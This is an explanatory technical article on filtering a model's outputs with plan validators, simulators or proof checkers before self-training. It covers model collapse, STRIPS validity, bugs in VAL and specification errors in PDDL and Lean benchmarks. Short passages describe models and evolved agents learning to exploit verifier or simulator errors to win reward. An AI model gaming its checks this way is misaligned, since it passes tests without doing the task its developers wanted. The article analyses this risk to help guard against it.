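# Filtering a generative model's outputs with an external simulator or verifier before self-training: what the filter guarantees and what it misses

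## What it means to filter a model's outputs before training on them

A generative model is a program that produces new outputs, such as text, images, computer code or plans of action, that resemble the examples it learned from. It produces them by sampling. For instance, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, draws one, appends it and repeats. Ten attempts at the same problem can therefore produce ten different solutions, some right and some wrong. The model's solve rate on a problem is the probability that a single sample is correct.

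In self-training, a model trains on its own outputs. In the filtered version, it trains only on outputs that a verifier, a separate program or model, has accepted. In each round, the model samples several outputs for each of a large set of problems. The verifier checks them, and the training program discards those that fail. The model then trains on the remaining outputs, the accepted set, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing ordinary training on a small new dataset. The updated model starts the next round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this procedure "generate-verify-retrain" in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*.

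Every formal verifier checks outputs against a specification, such as the answer key for a school arithmetic problem, a test suite for a computer program, or the theorem statement for a formal proof. Acceptance means that the output agrees with the specification, which may not capture what people wanted.

### Training without a filter

Training raises the probability of whatever the examples contain, including mistakes. If a model gets a certain kind of problem wrong 30% of the time, about 30% of its unfiltered samples on those problems will be wrong, and training on them teaches the model to keep making errors at about the same rate. The samples contain no information that the model lacked. In practice, repeating this process tends to make the model worse, because each round uses a finite sample in which some rare outputs are missing by chance and some accidental errors are overrepresented,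 and the next round starts from the model trained on that sample. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes in its survey of the theory that error inherited from earlier generations can persist through later rounds. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, compared training with and without a filter, using a four-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Without the filter, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems and trained on one of the eight, picked at random. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 80.5% to 82.1% after one round, then fell every round, to 73.2% after the fifth. Judging by the first round alone, a filter would have seemed unnecessary. When Zhang kept only solutions whose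 final answer matched the key, accuracy rose to 86.6% by the third round and ended at 85.8%. The filtered condition also trained on about six times as many examples in the first round, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but a shortage of examples does not obviously explain a steady fall.

Yi and colleagues found the same contrast in images. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits grew sharper when the output was filtered, but degraded badly and lost variety when it wasn't. The researchers attribute the improvement to outside information that the verifier adds through its yes-or-no judgments. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) had already argued that this kind of selection can prevent collapse. However, in the simplified statistical setting that Yi and colleagues analyse, the model converges to the verifier's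 approximation of the truth, so early gains level off or even reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

### Planning problems and the programs that check them

Automated planning, a branch of computer science, is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It suits this kind of training well because its problems have exact rules. A state is the set of facts true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

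Blocksworld, a standard test domain, has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. In *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation*, Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues give an instance with five blocks in two piles: block 1 on block 4, and block 2 on block 5 on block 3. The goal is a tower of blocks 4, 5, 3 and 2, from top to bottom. Picking up a block from the table has three preconditions: the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty. The action deletes those three facts and adds the fact that the hand holds the block. A plan that started by picking up block 4 would fail at the first step because block 1 is on top of it. The paper's twelve-action plan moves block 1 to the table, takes the other pile apart and builds the tower up from block 2.

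Planners usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998, largely so that planning programs could compete on common problems. In PDDL, a domain description lists the kinds of facts and actions that all problems of a family share, and a problem description lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The actions define a transition model, a function that determines whether an action is allowed in a given state and, if so, what the next state is. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the last state satisfies the goal. A validator is a verifier that checks this by executing the plan symbolically. A plan that passes is guaranteed to work only in the world the PDDL files describe. If the domain description omits the weight of the blocks, a plan that lifts a block too heavy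 for the hand will pass.

Validating a plan takes little computation. Gieselmann and colleagues calculate the work as the length of the plan multiplied by the largest number of precondition and effect facts that any one action has, which comes to at most about a hundred look-ups for the twelve-action plan above. Finding a plan can be enormously harder. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, finding any solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. In Blocksworld, it is easy to find a valid plan but hard to find the shortest one. Fast Downward, a leading conventional planner, had 20 minutes per problem to find the shortest plan and solved none of the 1,000 test problems with 26 to 100 blocks. A validator doesn't make that search easier, because it checks only whether a plan works, not whether a shorter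 one exists.

The loop is worth running because the validator can identify correct plans that it couldn't construct itself. A model with a 5% solve rate will produce, on average, ten correct plans in 200 attempts, and the validator can pick out those ten.

### Two kinds of mistaken verdict

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is a separate quantity, which depends on both rates and on the share of the model's outputs that were wrong before filtering.

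A false negative discards a good sample. This matters most when the verifier keeps rejecting the same kind of correct answer, because that kind then disappears from the training data. A false positive puts a wrong example into the data for the model to imitate. The worst false positives are exploitable errors, which are tied to some feature of the output that the model can learn to produce. People estimate how often either mistake happens by auditing the verifier, which means checking a sample of its verdicts with a more reliable method.

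### External verifiers and models that judge themselves

An external verifier checks outputs using something other than the model that generated them, such as a validator, an answer key, or a person. The alternative is to prompt the same model to assess its own output. This is convenient because it works without a formal specification, but the error that led the model to generate a wrong plan may also lead it to accept that plan.

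*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) compares self-judgment with a validator's verdicts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, the model solved 57.2% at the first attempt. It solved 79.5% when it could criticise its own plan and try again up to ten times, and 92.7% when a validator supplied the verdicts. When the model judged its own plans, its most common error was approving a bad one, and it very rarely rejected a good one. The gap was smaller on a set of parcel-delivery problems, where the model solved 93.2% with self-judgment and 95.0% with the validator.

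Self-judgment helped much more when the prompt made the model imitate a validator. Simply asking the model to evaluate the plan raised accuracy on the validation problems from 56.1% to 57.5%. Giving it the action definitions and telling it to check each precondition and write out each resulting state raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. In these experiments the models retried problems but were not retrained. The models are also two years old, so the exact percentages are out of date.

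A filter can also rely on agreement among the model's own samples instead of an external verdict. In one of Zhang's conditions, the filter had no answer key and kept whatever matched the most common answer among the eight samples. Accuracy peaked at 86.1%, half a point below the run with the key, probably because about 78% of the model's samples were correct in the first round, so the majority was usually right. When most samples share a mistake, this filter will keep it. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of self-improvement is governed by the "generation-verification gap", which is roughly how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. They report that a version of the gap grows with pretraining compute.

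### Three uses of a verdict

A verifier can also select among a model's answers at the time of use, without any training. Gieselmann and colleagues sample many plans for a new problem and return the shortest valid one. Increasing the number of samples per problem from ten to a thousand reduced the average length of their starting model's Blocksworld plans from 69 actions to 60. Because the model does not change, the next problem needs just as many samples, and a verifier error affects only one answer.

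When the filter selects training data, as in the loop above, the model learns from the accepted outputs and can then do well with fewer samples. It also learns from any mistakes the filter accepted, so a wrong plan in the training set affects later answers to problems the verifier never checked.

The verdict can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier scores each sampled output, typically 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the expected score. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that keeping only correct outputs approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because a reward of 0 cancels the contribution of every rejected sample. However, Yi and colleagues observe that in reward maximisation a good model is one that scores highly, whereas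 they judge a filtered model by how closely it recovers the true source of the data. A model can also score highly by learning to exploit the verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that when these errors are systematic, longer training cannot reliably overcome them, and performance may stall or collapse.

### Earlier loops of the same kind

Programs that improve by learning from their own results are almost as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that learned to play better than its author within eight to ten hours of machine time. One version adjusted how it scored positions while playing against a fixed version, and replaced the fixed version if it won. Samuel later wrote that this learning soon reached a plateau because people had chosen the features it could score. Jabbari Arfaee,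 Zilles and Holte applied the loop to planning and search in *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions*, and extended the work in a 2011 journal article, *Learning heuristic functions for large state spaces*. They started with a weak heuristic, a rule that estimates the distance to the goal, and let a search program solve whatever problems it could. They used the solved problems to train a better heuristic, then tried it on the unsolved ones. On a sliding-tile puzzle with fifteen tiles, the search effort per problem fell nearly fortyfold between the first learned heuristic and the last, while the solutions went from 1.2% longer than the optimum to 7.7% longer. The loop trained only on valid solutions but did not require them to be short.

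AlphaGo learned from human games and then from games against itself (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named one form of the self-training loop expert iteration. A slow tree search, the "expert", finds strong moves, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search. AlphaGo Zero ran a similar loop starting from random play and beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 (Silver and Hassabis, DeepMind, 2017). The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, applied the pattern to language models (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), citing expert iteration as an inspiration. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the filter kept the text if the final answer matched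 the key. After repeated rounds, the model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. Questions it never answered correctly gave it nothing to learn from, so the team supplied the right answer as a hint and had the model reason back from it. STaR's filter checked only the final answer, which is a small part of the trace, the whole text a model produces for a problem. Faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer could therefore pass, whereas a plan validator examines every action in a plan.

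## Checking a plan against the transition model, step by step

To check each action in a plan, a validator needs exact definitions of a state, an action and a goal. Gieselmann and colleagues use the classical definitions, which date back to STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. With these definitions, the validator only has to compare sets.

### States, actions and valid plans

A single fact is called an atom. For example, the atom on(A, B) means that block A is on block B. A state s is a set of atoms, and any atom not in the set counts as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

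An action a consists of three sets of atoms: its preconditions, pre(a), the atoms it deletes, del(a), and the atoms it adds, add(a). The transition model is then

F(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

If the current state contains all of an action's preconditions, the checker removes the atoms the action deletes, then inserts the atoms it adds. All other atoms stay the same. If any precondition is missing, the action has no next state and the plan fails.

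When an action both deletes and adds the same atom, the result depends on which happens first. Suppose a robot's move action deletes its old location and adds its new one, and a plan moves the robot from the kitchen to the kitchen. Deleting first leaves the robot in the kitchen, but adding first leaves it with no location. Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, observe that planning researchers seem to agree that the atom should be true afterward, so their definition deletes first.

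A goal g is also a set of atoms, and a state s satisfies it if g ⊆ s. Goals usually contain only a few atoms, so many different states can satisfy the same goal.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a₍T−1₎, where T is its length. Starting from the initial state s₀, each action produces the next state, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ). The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is applied (pre(aₜ) ⊆ sₜ) and the goal holds in the final state (g ⊆ s_T). Howey, Long and Fox (2004), whose paper *VAL* describes the validator that most planning competitions use, call a plan executable if it meets the precondition requirement, whether or not it reaches the goal.

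PDDL files describe actions with placeholders, so that one description of picking up a block x covers every block. These are the four Blocksworld actions in the domain file *4 Op-blocks world*:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
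| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |

Here clear(x) means that nothing is on top of x and the hand isn't holding it. The pick-up action takes a block off the table, and unstack takes one off another block.

### The algorithm and its cost

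The check follows the definition almost word for word:

```
check(s0, plan, g):
    s = s0
    for each action a in the plan, in order:
        if a is not a properly formed action: reject
        if pre(a) is not contained in s: reject
        s = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
    if g is contained in s: accept
    otherwise: reject
```

The test for properly formed actions matters more for generated plans than for those of a conventional planner, which can only choose from the actions in the file. A language model can write an action that doesn't exist, name a fourth block in a three-block problem, or leave out an argument. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) includes this test in its definition of a valid plan. Each action must refer to a declared action, and its objects must have the right types. A plan that loads a city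 into a truck would fail this test before any preconditions were checked.

Checking a plan takes at most the T × M look-ups given earlier, plus one for each atom in the goal, where M is the largest number of precondition and effect atoms in any one action. In the table above, M is 8 (for unstack), regardless of the number of blocks.

Abdulaziz and Lammich used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that their validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition of validity. Such a validator produces no false positives or false negatives relative to the PDDL files, which is true of few other verifiers.

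### Four candidate plans for one problem

In an example with three blocks, A starts on B, and B and C start on the table. The goal is the single atom on(B, C). A model samples four candidate plans.

The first candidate unstacks A from B, puts A on the table, picks up B and stacks it on C. Its states are:

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | on(A, B), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), handempty |
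| unstack(A, B) | holding(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(B), clear(C) |
| put-down(A) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| pick-up(B) | holding(B), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C) |
| stack(B, C) | on(B, C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |

Each action's preconditions appear in the row above it. For instance, pick-up(B) needs clear(B), ontable(B) and handempty, and all three hold once A is on the table. The last row contains on(B, C), so the validator accepts the plan. The plan is also the shortest possible, because A and B both have to move, and each needs one action to lift it and another to set it down.

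Another candidate plan picks up B and stacks it on C without first removing A. The starting state contains ontable(B) and handempty but lacks clear(B), because A is on top of B. The validator rejects the plan at its first action, without updating the state.

If a validator skipped the precondition test and just applied the effects, picking up B would give the state on(A, B), holding(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C). Stacking B on C would then give on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty. This state contains the goal atom, so the validator would accept the plan. But the state is impossible, because A can't be on B if B is clear. Checking only that the final state contains the goal is therefore not enough. The documentation for *VAL* describes an option that continues past a failed precondition to help people find further faults, but the program still counts the plan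 as a failure. VAL can also suggest repairs, which in this case would amount to making clear(B) true.

A third candidate unstacks A, puts it down and stops. Both actions can be executed, leaving all three blocks on the table and the hand empty. That state doesn't contain on(B, C), so the plan is executable but invalid. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same problem with coloured blocks, but there the same two actions form a valid plan when the goal is to have every block on the table.

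The last candidate begins like the first, moving A from B to the table. It then picks A up and puts it down again before moving B, which makes six actions in total. Picking A up from the table produces the same state that followed unstack(A, B), and putting it down restores the state with all three blocks on the table. The plan then picks up B, stacks it on C and ends in the same final state as the four-action plan. The validator accepts this plan too, because every precondition holds, the goal is true at the end, and the definition of validity does not penalise redundant actions.

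The filter therefore keeps two plans out of four. A model trained on both would learn the wasted movement along with the solution, unless a later stage, such as a graph search, removes the loop.

### What acceptance guarantees

Everything so far concerns sets of atoms. A short theorem connects this to whether the plan will work when executed.

If the algorithm accepts a plan, the plan will run from start to finish in the world and the goal will be true at the end, provided two assumptions hold. The first is that s₀ correctly describes the world at the start. The second is that every action a in the plan behaves as defined: whenever its preconditions are true, the action succeeds, and afterwards the atoms in add(a) are true, those in del(a) but not in add(a) are false, and all others are unchanged.

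We prove by induction on t that after t steps, the first t actions have succeeded and sₜ describes the world correctly. For t = 0, no action has happened yet, and s₀ is correct by assumption. Now suppose the claim holds for some t smaller than T. The algorithm has checked that pre(aₜ) ⊆ sₜ, so the preconditions of aₜ are true in the world, and the action succeeds. Its effects in the world are those F computes, so sₜ₊₁ is also correct. The claim therefore holds for t = T. Since the algorithm has also checked that g ⊆ s_T, the goal is true after the last step.

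Vladimir Lifschitz published a soundness theorem of this kind for STRIPS in 1987, and *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a version checked in Isabelle, also proved by induction over the plan. The same file contains a proof that actions, as PDDL executes them, always behave as their definitions predict, so within the PDDL model the guarantee needs no further evidence about how actions behave. That actions in a warehouse or by a robot arm also behave as defined is an empirical claim, which no proof about the validator can establish.

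The theorem covers only accepted plans. It assumes that an action succeeds when its preconditions are true, but assumes nothing about what happens when they are false. For example, a strong enough hand might be able to lift B with A still balanced on top and put B on C, as the goal requires, but the validator would reject that plan. Overly strict preconditions therefore make the filter reject some plans that work, though the plans it accepts are still sound.

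### The four assumptions

A developer who relies on an accepted plan as a training example has to assume that the transition model matches the world, that the program implements the definitions, that the goal captures what people wanted, and that the text in the training set is the text that passed the check.

The assumption that the model matches the world is stronger than it looks, because the classical definitions leave so much out. Nau (2020), in *Chapter 2 Deliberation with Deterministic Models*, lists the simplifications: a finite world that changes only when the planner acts, a single actor, no simultaneous actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty. Relaxing any one of them breaks the induction. Suppose each action fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The validator accepts the four-action plan above, which would work about 96% of the time, but it also accepts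 a plan of 69 actions, the average length of the Blocksworld plans from the starting model of Gieselmann and colleagues, which would work only half the time.

Richer models can include some of this, and VAL supports several of them. An action can take time, and a condition may have to hold for its whole duration, as when a lift's door must stay shut until the ride is over. Quantities such as battery charge can change continuously while the action runs, so checking a condition can take more than looking up atoms in a set. In an example from Howey and colleagues, t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 must hold for all t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but −1 at t = 1, so a program that tested only the two ends would miss the violation. A validator has to find where such a function crosses zero, and Howey and colleagues restrict the functions that plans may contain so that VAL can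 do this. For conditions too complex to verify, VAL has an option to assume that they hold. A developer who filters training data with that option on is relying on this assumption too, and may later forget it.

Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, argue that a validator increases trust mainly because it is simpler than the planner and easier to inspect. Supporting durations and continuous change complicates the validator, which removes some of that advantage and makes its correctness harder to check. Even for basic plans, the code that defines a valid plan runs to 224 lines in VAL, against 50 in Abdulaziz and Lammich's formal definition, though the comparison is rough because the two programs support different features. Abdulaziz and Lammich also found invalid plans that VAL accepted.

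A formal proof removes most of the doubt about the program, but someone still has to read the definitions and agree that they are right. Years before anyone had verified a plan validator, Howey and colleagues pointed out that a proof of soundness is relative to its authors' formulation of the rules. Planning languages contain ambiguities that reasonable people resolve differently, so two programs can each correctly implement their authors' reading of PDDL and still give different verdicts on the same plan.

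The goal can also omit something the person who asked for the plan wanted. In the example, the goal is only on(B, C). If that person expected A to end up back on top of the tower, the validator would accept a four-action plan that fails to do what they wanted. Adding on(A, B) to the goal would fix that. Requirements on intermediate steps are harder to include because a goal describes only the last state. Huang and colleagues require the yellow block to move immediately after every move of the red block. The obvious four-action plan for their problem breaks this rule, but a validator using the original files would accept it. Huang and colleagues wrote new PDDL files to encode their constraints and checked the plans against those. Howey and colleagues mention goals that nobody can express in any planning language, including political, ambiguous, secret and changeable ones. For those, a validator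 can still establish that a plan is executable, but a person has to judge the rest.

The last assumption is that the training example matches what the validator checked. The validator reads a list of actions that software extracts from the model's output, and that software can silently repair the plan, for instance by dropping a malformed line or stopping at the first complete plan. If the training set keeps the original output, it contains text that never passed the check. The problem statement has to match too, because each training example pairs a problem with a plan. The model may see the problem in English while the validator reads a PDDL file. If the English puts A on C but the file puts A on B, a plan that is valid for the file becomes a wrong answer to the English problem.

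Gieselmann and colleagues reduce this risk by having their model read and write tokens built directly from PDDL. They train on shortened plans that may differ from every sample the validator accepted, but each transition comes from an accepted plan, so the induction above still applies. This argument doesn't cover other kinds of editing, for which the simplest safeguard is to run the check again on the final training file.

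### What acceptance leaves open

Even when all four assumptions hold, a developer can read too much into a passed check. The most visible problem is that a valid plan can be much longer than necessary, with far more waste than one unnecessary lift. Gieselmann and colleagues trained their starting model on valid plans from Fast Downward, run in a quick setting. On 625 Blocksworld test problems with known optimal plan lengths, the planner in that setting found a shortest plan only 62 times. Its plans averaged 52 actions, while the shortest plans averaged 30.

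Acceptance also doesn't rule out harms that the atoms can't express. If a delivery domain records only where the parcels and vehicles are, a plan that sends an empty aircraft on an extra return flight will pass, because no state includes fuel, noise or the crew's working hours. The closed-world assumption doesn't help, since it only makes an atom false when a state omits it, and the domain has no atoms for these facts. Adding preconditions helps only with harms that someone anticipated.

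The verdict covers only the actions, so any reasoning that the model wrote out before them goes unchecked, as it did in STaR.

The theorem also does not carry over to the retrained model, because it covers only one plan for one problem. The model still samples its next plan one token at a time, and nothing in that process tests preconditions. After 15 rounds of training on valid plans only, the model of Gieselmann and colleagues still failed on 5.6% of the Sokoban test problems, meaning that none of its ten sampled plans was valid. The figure was 5.4% before the first round. This lack of improvement is not very surprising, because the team selected for shorter plans. On Labyrinth, a puzzle about finding a way through a grid whose rows and columns can shift, failures fell from 3.3% to 1.3% but did not disappear.

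## Testing the validator and the specification it relies on

A validator can accept a bad plan because its own code has a bug or because the PDDL files misdescribe the world or the goal. These faults need separate fixes and different tests. Comparing the validator with a second one can expose a bug in its code, but not a mistake in the PDDL files, because both validators read the same files.

### Bugs in plan validators

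Abdulaziz and Lammich compared their verified validator with VAL and with INVAL, which Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the published definition of PDDL closely. They used plans that Fast Downward generated for 27 families of problems from past planning competitions. The validators' results differed mainly because VAL crashed on 111 instances. The paper's counts of accepted plans imply that all these crashes occurred in seven of the families, and that VAL returned no result for a third of the peg-solitaire plans.

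The filter needs a rule for plans on which VAL crashes. If the script discards every plan that VAL doesn't mark as valid, each crash on a valid plan becomes a false negative, and the training data loses a third of its peg solitaire plans for reasons unrelated to the plans themselves. If the script discards only the plans that VAL marks as invalid, plans that crash VAL enter the training data unchecked. It is safer to record "no verdict" as a separate outcome and count how often it occurs in each family.

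Worse bugs appeared outside the competition problems. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that in a problem with objects named OA, OB, O and AOB, VAL treated the precondition P(OA, OB) as true when the state contained only P(O, AOB), and they built invalid plans that VAL accepted for this reason. Both pairs of names spell OAOB when joined, so VAL was apparently comparing them without a separator. Competition files tend to use names like b1 and b12, which can be split in only one way after joining, and that may be why the bug had gone unnoticed there. A training loop that generates its own problems, or has a language model write them, can't rely on the names being this easy to separate.

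VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions. With its type checker on, INVAL never finished when a file declared types in a circle, such as trucks as a kind of vehicle and vehicles as a kind of truck. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all these bugs to the projects' bug trackers. Their paper records no fixes, so it is worth testing the installed copy of VAL on the four-name example before using it to filter data.

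### What a proof of correctness covers

Tests find only the bugs they trigger. The alternative is to prove the program correct, which Abdulaziz and Lammich did in stages. They first defined a valid plan in Isabelle's mathematical language, without worrying about whether a computer could run the definition. They then wrote algorithms and proved that each gives the same answer as the definition it replaces. For example, the definition allows a truck to fill a slot for a vehicle if a chain of subtype declarations connects the two types. The algorithm looks for the chain by depth-first search, and they proved that the search succeeds exactly when a chain exists.

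The next stage uses an existing Isabelle library to automatically replace mathematical sets with balanced trees, which a computer can search quickly. Isabelle then translates the result into Standard ML, a programming language. Together, the lemmas prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that the checker accepts exactly the valid plans.

The verified program was still fast enough to be practical. It took at most 5 seconds on any competition plan, compared with 51 seconds for INVAL and under 1 second for VAL on the plans that VAL finished.

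Users still have to trust some parts without proof. The theorem starts from a problem already in memory, and nobody has proved that the parser translates the PDDL text into the right problem. If the parser dropped a precondition, the theorem would still be true, but of a different problem from the one in the file. The command-line program that passes the files in and prints the verdict is also unproved. Users must trust the definition too, though Abdulaziz and Lammich guard against mistakes in it by proving consequences that any sensible definition should have, such as that a well-typed plan never leads to a state containing undeclared objects.

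In plans with durations, two actions may interfere, meaning that one changes an atom that the other needs or changes. Under the definition that Abdulaziz and Koller use, interfering actions must not happen at the same instant, but any gap between them is enough. VAL instead requires a minimum gap, which is a setting. If the gap is set to 0.01 seconds and a passenger steps into a lift 0.005 seconds after the door finishes opening, VAL rejects a plan that the definition allows. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator avoids the setting by calculating with exact fractions. It therefore follows the definition more closely, but it is perhaps no more realistic, because a real door and passenger cannot coordinate to within a billionth of a second. A developer whose plans will run on machines may want VAL's minimum gap, provided that someone chose its value deliberately.

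Abdulaziz and Koller also ran both programs on temporal problems from the 2014 planning competition, and the verdicts agreed every time. This is some evidence that VAL is reliable, but the plans came from two conventional planners, which are built to produce valid plans. The comparison therefore barely tests how VAL handles the malformed and nearly correct plans that a language model produces.

Even verified programs can use different definitions. Wang and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, proved the correctness of a method for certifying that a problem has no solution. They wrote a simpler definition of a valid temporal plan and left the proof that it agrees with the 2022 definition for future work. Certificates of unsolvability would be useful in a training loop because, when every sampled plan for a problem fails, the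 validator's rejections don't show whether the problem is hard or a mistake in the file has made it impossible.

### Mistakes in the specification

Three small examples show how a correct validator can pass a plan that fails.

One possible error in the specification is a missing precondition. Suppose the Blocksworld file omits the requirement that y be clear before stack(x, y). Blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is on(A, C) and on(B, C), which puts two blocks directly on a third. The candidate plan picks up A, stacks it on C, then picks up B and stacks it on C. With the correct file, the validator rejects the last action because stacking A deleted clear(C). With the faulty file, every remaining precondition holds and the final state contains both goal atoms, so the validator accepts the plan. A model trained on such plans learns to stack blocks on ones that are already covered,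 and it may do so on solvable problems too.

A valid plan can still fail the user if the goal omits something the user wants. For example, a courier firm wants a parcel taken from the depot to Leeds, and the file gives the goal as at(parcel, Leeds). The shortest valid plan loads the van, drives to Leeds and unloads. This leaves the van in Leeds, but the firm needs it at the depot the next morning and didn't include that in the goal. A filter that keeps the shortest valid plan makes the problem worse because it discards any sample in which the van returns.

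The third example concerns a physics simulator, whose equations play the role of PDDL's preconditions. A two-fingered gripper presses on a box with 10 newtons from each side. Friction can then hold up a weight of 2 × μ × 10 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The simulator uses μ = 0.6, which gives 12 newtons, and a one-kilogram box weighs 9.8 newtons, so the simulated lift succeeds. The simulator's arithmetic is correct, but the real box is dusty, with μ = 0.4, so friction can hold only 8 newtons and the box slips.

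Selection tends to widen a gap like this, because it favours candidates that benefit from the simulator's errors. Karl Sims's *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) used a physics simulator as the filter. His program varied the bodies and control systems of simulated creatures made of blocks, scored them on tasks such as swimming and walking, and bred the next generation from the best. Sims warned that the creatures would inevitably evolve to exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, even a rounding error. A common defence is to repeat each simulation with different physical settings and keep only the candidates that succeed in all of them, though this covers only the quantities that someone thought to vary. The lift above fails whenever μ is below 0.49, so varying μ from 0.3 to 0.7 would have caught it.

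These mistakes are more common when a language model writes the specification from an English description. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how often this happens by checking whether a model's PDDL problem is equivalent to a correct one, even if the two are written differently. Of the problems written by GPT-4o, then a leading model, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the English description. In about seven cases in ten, therefore, a planner would have found a plan for the wrong problem and a validator would have accepted it.

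Today's models are much stronger, so the exact figures are out of date, but the fact that a formal description parses and can be solved is still weak evidence that it means what was intended. In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested four reasoning models, both as planners and as writers of formal descriptions. Adding constraints in plain English to standard problems consistently halved performance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports on a system that translated a model's mathematical answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Of the answers the system accepted, 84.5% were right. A wrong answer can pass such a check if it is mistranslated into a statement that is true.

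*Planetarium* deals with the problem file. *D-VAL* (2021) describes a tool that tests whether two domain files, which hold the actions, are functionally equivalent. It doesn't cover cases where one file uses a single atom for information that the other splits across two or more. Both tools need a correct file to compare against, so they are better suited to measuring how well a model writes specifications than to approving a new specification.

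A better verifier does not make up for criteria missing from the specification. Gupta and Joshi make this point about language models that judge answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In one study they survey, a weak judge's verdicts grew less reliable as training went on, while a strong judge's did not. But the rubric left out things that mattered. When other judges compared answers without seeing it, they preferred the model from before training to the one trained on the strong judge's scores for 78.4% of prompts.

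### The same two faults in formal proof

Formal mathematics has the strictest verifiers in use. Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, has a small program called the kernel that checks every inference in a proof. Developers of theorem-proving models therefore treat Lean's result as close to certain when they select training data. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the original problem, just as a PDDL goal may not match the intended task.

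Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across about 10,000 statements, and 398 of these findings came with a machine-checked proof that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate, because the audit counted several versions of the same collections, so one defect can appear many times, and because most findings are warnings about risky arithmetic that may be harmless. Exactly half of the 398 concern how one collection, ProverBench, uses axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

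One defective problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive, so its hypothesis also covers n = 0. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, which makes the sum 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the Lean statement is vacuously true, and a model can prove it in a few lines without any number theory.

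Another defect has the opposite effect and makes a true statement false. The original problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is contained in N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b becomes 0 and the result is 5. N therefore shrinks to {5, 10, 17, …}, which is contained in M instead.

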